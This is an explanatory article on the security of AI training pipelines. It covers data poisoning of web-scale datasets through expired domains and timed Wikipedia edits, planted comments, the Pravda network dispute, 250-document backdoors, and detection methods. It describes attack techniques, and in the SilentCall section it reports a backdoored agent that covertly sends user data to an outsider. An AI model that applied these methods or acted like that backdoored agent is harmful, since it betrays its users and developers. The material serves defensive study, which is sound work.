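# Security of machine-learning pipelines and training data, and how a major breach of an AI model could unfold

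## How a model is built and delivered, and what counts as a breach

Machine-learning security is the branch of computer security that deals with how attackers steal AI models, corrupt them or use them without permission, and what developers do to prevent it. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since models sit on servers that people log in to with passwords. The rest comes from the way developers make models. To make a language model, they run a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

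A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps, systems and suppliers that turns raw data into a model in use. Few developers control all of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Each handover requires one organisation to trust another, and attackers can exploit that trust. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models with as few as 250 documents. In 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, two companies that deliver models from the people who train them to the people who use them.

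### One model, from the web to the user

A company that wants to build a chatbot first needs a great deal of text. By one estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody can commission that much writing, so the company's crawlers copy public web pages, and the company adds collections from dataset publishers and commercial data brokers. This means trusting strangers, because whoever owns or can edit a page decides what the crawler picks up. Since most of the text is already public, tampering is a greater risk than theft. Data poisoning means putting chosen material into training data to change how the resulting model behaves, and at this step it may not require a break-in.

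The company's engineers then filter the text. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes the usual work: fixing errors, removing duplicates, putting everything into a consistent form and tracking versions. Filters are good at catching junk, but they can miss a poisoned page that reads like a normal one. Vassilev and colleagues concede that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult". An intruder or a dishonest employee could also alter the filter itself, or the cleaned files, which the engineers have little reason to inspect again.

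Pretraining, the first long training run on the whole corpus, comes next and is the expensive part. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The chips may belong to the developer or to a cloud company. The training program also installs and runs a good deal of outside code. Each outside package is called a dependency, and the developer trusts the people who wrote it about as much as its own staff. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts a package, a model file or a supplier to reach the people who rely on it.

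In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes the main parts of a training environment: notebooks in which researchers write and run code, rented computers that do the training, storage for the files that each run produces, and a registry of the best models. Hawkins works for IBM, attacking clients' systems at their request to test them. His scenarios all depend on valid credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system. Attackers find these in shared folders, internal wikis, employees' computers and public code repositories. The parts of the environment often hold credentials for one another, so an attacker who gets into the notebooks may also be able to get into the registry. An attacker with that much access can steal or change the training code, the data and the weights.

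A newly pretrained model does little except continue text. Fine-tuning, the later and smaller training that shapes behaviour, turns it into an assistant. The NIST taxonomy uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. People wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate, then compared alternative answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences and trained the main model to score well on those predictions. Developers often hire contractors through specialist firms to do this writing and comparing. The developer therefore trusts people it has never met to rate honestly, and trusts their employer to guard the instructions, from which a competitor could learn what the next model is supposed to do.

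Attackers can also target fine-tuning data, which is smaller than the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned ratings made a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse when they contained a particular word or phrase. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called the trigger.

Evaluation is supposed to catch such things. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside testers, test the model, and *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an approval gate that combines automatic tests with human review. But testers can only try the inputs they think of. According to the NIST glossary, a backdoor's trigger must hardly ever appear in normal use, because otherwise it would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. At this step, the developer trusts that its tests resemble the situations that matter. Someone could also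 falsify the results, and each outside tester adds another set of credentials to an unreleased model.

The finished weights go into storage. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, which RAND says helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice and stop. But the weights cannot simply stay in storage. RAND names five settings in which they need protection, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. The study lists 38 distinct routes to the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Irregular's chief executive is a co-author). Most people who work with a model need its answers, not the file, so one of RAND's remedies is to give them an interface that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy.

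Some developers publish their weights, usually on a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site for downloading models and datasets. Downloaders trust that the hub delivers what the developer uploaded and that the account belongs to the developer it names. They may also be trusting the file format. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes model files containing code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Hashes, signatures and provenance help downloaders check what they receive. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that shows whether the file has changed. A signature is cryptographic proof of who issued the file. Provenance is the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people have done to it since.

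The last stage is serving, which means running the model for users. The developer may do this itself or leave it to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware for other companies. Users trust the provider to run the model it advertises and to keep their questions private. An intruder at this stage could copy the questions, take customers' keys, or swap the model for an altered one. RAND adds that customers expect a model to be available online at any time, which limits how far anyone can isolate the machines that hold it.

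### Why tampering can leave no trace

If a bank suspects that someone has tampered with its payment software, its engineers can search the source code for the line that sends money to the wrong account and look up who added it. This is laborious, and skilled attackers hide things well, but the instruction is somewhere in the code. A model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with a given input. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* concludes that a tampered model is hard to tell from a sound one without deep analysis.

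Vassilev and colleagues mention attempts to find backdoors with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and to detect triggers when users send them, but they present both as proposals. More training may not remove a backdoor either. In experiments, backdoors have survived later fine-tuning and even safety training. As a fallback, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and building the application around it so that a bad answer can do only limited damage. This is sensible advice, but it implies that nobody can yet certify a model as free of backdoors.

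A matching hash shows that a model file has not changed since the developer hashed it, but it does not detect earlier poisoning of the training data. Suppose a developer finishes a model on Monday and publishes its hash, and a customer downloads the file on Friday and computes the same value. If a poisoned page entered the training crawl months before, the hash still matches, because the poison had already affected the weights when the developer hashed them. A valid signature also shows that the developer issued the file, but the developer may not have known about the poisoning.

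Hashes are more useful for the training data. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers issue them so that a downloader can tell whether someone has replaced a page since the publisher listed it. A page that was already bad when it was listed still passes the check. Judging that page would require its provenance, and for text from the open web the record may well include only an address and a date.

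### Copying, changing and unauthorised use

A confidentiality breach occurs when someone without authority reads or copies weights, data or secrets. SecurityWeek points out that the owner may never notice the theft, because the original stays in place. RAND concentrates on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. The thief needs hardware, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. The developer can then neither monitor how the thief uses the model nor switch it off.

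Stealing know-how is different from stealing model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights, which a developer can keep on central servers, with techniques, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. This makes the techniques harder to guard. But unlike a thief with the weights, a thief who has only the techniques must still find the data and chips and train a model.

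In an integrity breach, someone without authority changes data, code or weights. The developer still has its model and may keep selling the altered version, so the harm falls on users first. Repair depends on knowing when the change happened. If an intruder altered the stored weights last week, the developer can restore an older copy. If the pretraining data was altered, the only thorough remedy may be to train the model again, at roughly the original cost.

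Unauthorised use means running the model without permission, typically with a stolen credential, and it leaves the weights untouched. The intruder may also resell the access. Security people call this LLMjacking when the access is another customer's paid account. It is the easiest breach to end, since the owner can cancel the key. But if a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, a few hours of access might be all an attacker wants. A single incident can also involve every type of breach described here, because the key that lets an intruder use a model may later open the storage where the weights are.

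Specialists use two larger vocabularies for this subject. One, the NIST taxonomy, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (availability, integrity, privacy or misuse) and by what the attacker controls, such as training data, the model itself or documents the model reads while in use. Its "privacy" category includes the theft of model weights. "Misuse" means getting a model to produce output that its owner has tried to block. A paying customer with a valid account can do this, so misuse is not the same as unauthorised use. Availability attacks disrupt a service, and can do so without anyone copying or changing a model.

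MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which is still updated, follows the course of an attack instead. It lists 16 tactics, or aims an attacker may pursue, including reconnaissance, credential access, lateral movement (going from one system to the next) and exfiltration (getting the data out). Under persistence, the aim of keeping a foothold, it includes leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model, which would remain even if the company changed every password. MITRE, an American non-profit, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, and draws on both real attacks and exercises by red teams, who attack a system with the owner's consent. An entry therefore doesn't prove that a criminal has ever tried the technique, and each technique is labelled feasible, demonstrated or realized. Acquiring AI material from public sources to prepare an attack is labelled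 realized. Collecting public datasets, one form of this, is labelled demonstrated, and searching a target's technical blogs is labelled only feasible.

### When a breach is a major one

Companies have security incidents all the time, and most of them say nothing about AI models in particular. An incident is a major public breach of an AI model if it meets three conditions:

- It affected the model, its training data or its behaviour.
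- The developer or a supplier has confirmed it.
- It harmed or exposed people outside the company.

The theft of a payroll file from an AI company doesn't count as a breach here because it doesn't involve the model. An anonymous post offering a famous model's weights for sale doesn't count either, at least until someone with access to the logs confirms the theft. A poisoning experiment that researchers run on their own model is also excluded because it harms no outsider. Requiring confirmation means the test will undercount breaches, since it leaves out thefts that nobody notices.

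California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a much higher threshold. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if this results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer that discovers a critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's annual report on these incidents is anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company had the breach.

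Even with a looser test, people disagree on whether a major breach has already happened. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak could count as a major breach because it exposes everyone against whom a stranger might use the model, but a leak alone is not enough if a breach requires an identifiable victim. An older candidate is Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users corrupted in less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a real poisoning attack, although nobody had to break into anything. The intrusions of 2026 also leave it unclear whether a break-in at a company that stores or runs models is a breach of the models themselves if nobody can show that the intruders copied or changed one.

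## Poisoning public web data

Like the users who corrupted Tay, someone who wants to poison pretraining data may not need to break into any system. Researchers had known for years that a little poisoned data can change a model, but most assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a dataset, one requiring a little money and the other good timing.

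### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the sites that host them. The publishers don't distribute the pictures themselves because they would fill several hundred terabytes and sharing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. But website owners only rent their domain names, and some stop paying. Whoever registers a lapsed name can put any picture at the listed address. The list and the caption stay the same, so a researcher who downloads the dataset a year later gets a different picture from the one its publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

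They looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how much of each dataset was for sale. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The table gives their figures for five datasets. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

| Dataset (year) | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable images |
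|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |

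Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its data.

The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 of the 408 million images it lists. The $60 covers a year's rent at July 2023 prices, so an attacker would have to keep paying until the victims had downloaded their copies.

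Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged requests to them, without serving any pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains. Even so, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

The researchers tested the damage on a private copy of LAION-400M, which they used to train a model that matches pictures to descriptions. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then mislabeled the chosen picture in six cases out of ten. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged harmless pictures as unsafe about 90% of the time. The $60 figure does not apply to these results, because it covers the cheapest images regardless of their captions. This experiment needed captions that mentioned the target, so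 the researchers allowed themselves $1,000 worth of domains, still a small sum.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M. This is only mildly reassuring, because about 183 million of that dataset's images had changed since its release and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains.

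### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker can get a bad edit into training data by making it just before the Wikipedia article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers download snapshots instead. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes one of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the article is copied. But if the edit is in place when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

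The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could usually predict from earlier snapshots when an article would be copied, to within about half an hour. They then checked 18 months of edit history and found that editors took more than an hour to undo a change in about a third of cases. For each article, they calculated the chance that a bad edit would survive until the article was copied, counting it as zero if the edit might come too late to be included. With the best timing, the chance averaged 6.5% across all articles.

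The researchers estimated the 6.5% figure without editing any articles. It assumes that editors would treat a poisoned edit like any other bad edit, that the attacker tries once per article, and that Wikimedia does not block the accounts involved. The last assumption is plainly false for an attack on the whole encyclopedia, as the researchers concede. For a single article, 6.5% is about a one in fifteen chance, which an attacker could improve by trying again. The researchers also examined 35 other languages and found that the attacker's chances were higher in 22 of them, reaching 25.3% in one. Smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

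### What the fixes cost

Dataset publishers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image along with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any image that does not match. This works, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the researchers' copies from 2018, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

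Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues gave img2dataset, the most popular downloading program, an option to check them. Users may not turn it on, since PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of faces, already had hashes and almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the hashes. LAION made its hashes optional because many users would rather keep the images that a check would reject. Three more datasets were released without hashes after the paper first came out.

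The paper's peer reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new security flaw. The researchers replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are correct, but the reply matters more to anyone training a model on one of these datasets.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed two defenses for Wikipedia snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order. If the job ran over 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, about 89.5% of articles would be safe from a single edit. This takes little effort, but it fails against someone who repeats the edit from several accounts. The second is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. A day's wait would catch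 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. However, the data would be slightly older, and Wikimedia would have to decide whom to trust. Articles with little activity and Wikipedias in small languages would still be vulnerable. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshot schedule.

Neither remedy helps much with the open web. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no trusted originals to compare its pages with and no moderators to review them.

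### From a comment box into a model

Most pretraining text comes from archives of crawled web pages. In Dolma 3, a public training corpus, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents and Wikipedia only 0.067%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on other people's websites.

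The researchers worked on saved copies of pages, so they posted nothing on the live web. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced those comments with false ones and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters that developers use. About 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13% of all pages still containing a planted comment. The same approach failed with online advertisements because a crawler does not pick up their text.

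Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than the whole of Wikipedia. The comparison overstates the threat, because an attacker would have to get a comment onto every page that has any, past every login and moderator. The planted comments also average fewer than 40 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller than their share of the pages. But 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many in, and most of those pages would have no comment section.

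Once poisoned text is in the corpus, it must still change the model's behaviour. The team also trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on text containing traces of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Fine-tuning then removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Leading models are far larger, and these results are not a safe basis for predicting whether they would keep more or less of the bias.

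In medicine, even a weak effect could hurt someone. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, another public corpus. Replacing 0.001% of its tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to pass on medical errors. Nobody planted the false text in the real corpus, and the study did not test whether an attacker could. According to its supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from the PubMed archives of research papers, which a stranger cannot edit as easily as a web page. The paper proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This works however the error got in, though presumably only for facts in the database.

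### Whether the Pravda network changes what chatbots answer

Most people looking for evidence from outside the laboratory cite the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. It published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The pages are so awkward to read that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected in 2025 that they were meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

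Such pages could influence a chatbot in two ways, and much of the argument comes from confusing them. The first is data poisoning, in which the pages get into the training data and may alter the model's weights. The effect then lasts until the developer retrains the model. The second arises because many chatbots also search the web while they answer and may repeat what they find. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the problem goes away once the search engine drops the site.

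The dispute began with NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave no clear answer in the rest. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which seems to refer to live search. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), changed this to a claim about training data, which the audit had not shown.

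Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower number. On a single day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the falsehood. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for grouping claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder separates the two, but nobody can check how well without the scoring rules. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) reports that one of its academics tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot and that both chatbots dismissed the claims, though the writer admits that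 this is anecdotal.

Almost all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found appeared in answers to narrow questions about things that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce, and that there is little sign of grooming. The data-void explanation is convincing, but the conclusion about grooming doesn't follow from it, because a propagandist who wanted to groom a chatbot would do best to write about exactly those topics. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues allow that someone may create a void deliberately. Their experiment also provides little evidence about training, because they used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, which can search.

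The audits of 2026 have the same limitation, and their results vary enormously:

- In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each. The questions dealt with topics that mainstream outlets had ignored, and GDI (the Global Disinformation Index) attributes the result to live search.
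- The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six of which supported the claims of a different Russian outfit, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos also warns of false material placed on respectable-looking sites for chatbots to find.
- The German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network cited in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* (2026).

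The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. An audit limited to questions about data voids measures how a chatbot behaves in the worst case, but not how often an ordinary user runs into a data void. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* (2026) estimates ordinary exposure, at a minimum of 500,000 Russian-influenced answers a month in the European Union. This figure is the product of several rough guesses, the first of which counts each person who gets news from chatbots as one visit. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

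A set of 73 documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, gives better evidence of intent. Bloomberg obtained the documents, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* (2026), and they include a plan for some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Even this plan relied on pushing the pages up the search results.

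Showing an effect through training would require testing a model with web search switched off, ideally against an otherwise identical model trained without the network's pages. None of these audits did this. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, come closer by comparing open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. Unexpectedly, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. They attribute this largely to the mix of training text, the languages covered and the form of the questions. Training data therefore seems to matter, but this is not evidence that anyone planted it.

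The team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, did not wait for proof before removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. It believes it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. However, a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study in which trained readers labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. Judging each page by its content worked better, but even the strongest language model tested scored only 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms.

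## A backdoor from 250 documents

Filters and blocklists miss some planted text, so a developer needs to know how much of it would do harm. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed in 2024 that an attacker controlled 0.1%. This approach implied that large models were safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

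Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using a training budget efficiently, so larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount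 of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The backdoor was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish if a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests is hard to test at that stage because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

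To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are, so fluent prose scores low and random characters score high. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100.

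The largest model trained on 20 tokens for each of its 13 billion weights, or 260 billion tokens in total. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of its data. Although this share was about 22 times larger, the attack worked no better. If anything, it worked slightly worse, since perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones.

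The timing also suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. In Anthropic's account of the experiment, the two largest models responded normally to the trigger until they had processed roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then their responses quickly got worse. This happened about a quarter of the way through training in the runs with 500 documents and a little after the halfway point in the runs with 250. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

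### Fixed count or fixed share

In an experiment that needed less computing, the researchers varied the poisoned share more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack had similar success rates in runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. It became less efficient only when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a training program processes before it adjusts the weights. Pages that an attacker plants on the web are unlikely to cluster this way.

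The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the researchers tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

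The count is only nearly constant. For the Llama results, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for k shows that a hundredfold increase in n raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Training settings had a larger effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

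*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) relates damage to the poisoned share of the training data, ε, rather than to the number of poisoned documents. It measures damage, Δ, as the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text divided by that of an otherwise identical clean model, minus one. In the paper's training runs, Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number.

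The fractional exponent is puzzling because smooth models generally give a = 2. Small movements away from the best weights do almost no harm, and poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, so the damage grows with ε². Halder and colleagues get fractional exponents from a simplified regression model with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. If q describes the tail, with a smaller q meaning more extreme examples, the exponent is q/(q+2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33. Halving the poisoned share would then reduce the damage by about a third in the first case and 60% in the second.

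This neither supports nor contradicts the near-constant count of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues measure how much a model deteriorates on ordinary text, and they state that they do not measure whether a backdoor works. Their poisoned shares are also larger than those in backdoor research. Because they compare models trained on the same number of tokens, doubling the share also doubles the count, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

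The theory limits what people should conclude from the 250 documents. A small, fixed number of documents may teach a model one narrow response with little effect on its general quality. The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to suspect anything.

### From gibberish to a usable attack

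The largest model in the experiment, with 13 billion weights, is small by current standards. At the same 20 tokens per weight, a model with 520 billion weights would need 10.4 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about four parts in 100 million of its training data. The pattern held over a twentyfold range of sizes, which is good evidence that it would hold for somewhat larger models but weaker evidence for the largest. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

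Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more difficulty with backdoors that insert bad code or bypass safety measures. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a more complex behaviour in an agent, a model that can operate other software. After fine-tuning, the agent sent data to an outsider when its instructions contained a certain date, while still giving the user the same answer as before. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered the benign ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would presumably make the attack easier to notice. This is some evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters for harmful behaviours too, but it comes from fine-tuning, where the dataset an attacker needs to access is much more closely controlled.

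Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any poisoned page into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that one page would get in could make that page longer. The usual filters remove most pages with planted comments.

This backdoor, from the best-known poisoning experiment, might also fail against a developer who uses a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, as some do. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting, it removed the kind of poison that teaches a model to produce gibberish. About two-thirds of the false claims they had planted survived, however, so ordinary-looking propaganda would often get through.

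Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from a real attack. They put the poison directly into the training data, and they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the developer's staff read 100,000 chosen at random. Their chance of finding even one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^100,000, or about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 12 million. At a minute per document, this would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work, assuming the reader recognised a poisoned document on sight.

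Software can check the whole corpus. A filter that caught 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. That is too many to investigate, but the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would be well below the 100 that failed in the experiments. Because the number needed for an attack is nearly constant, defenders don't have to find every poisoned document. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant ten times as many.

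Souly and colleagues mention filters that search for improbable strings of text, which they say raise false alarms because ordinary data also contains many odd strings. Graf and colleagues propose paying more attention to where the text came from. A developer could remove website comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare successive copies of a page to find recent additions. These proposals would help against planted comments but do little about a page the attacker owns.

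Searching the training data for a backdoor's trigger may miss some poison, because the trigger may not appear there. Souly and colleagues cite work in which Bouaziz and others (2025) trained a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to a particular output, so it could help a developer trace a known backdoor to the documents that caused it. But the developer first needs an example of the bad output, and getting one usually requires knowing the trigger.

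### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a model rarely has its training data, so it can usually examine only the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that detects backdoors from the model alone. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works because language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise poisoned examples particularly well.

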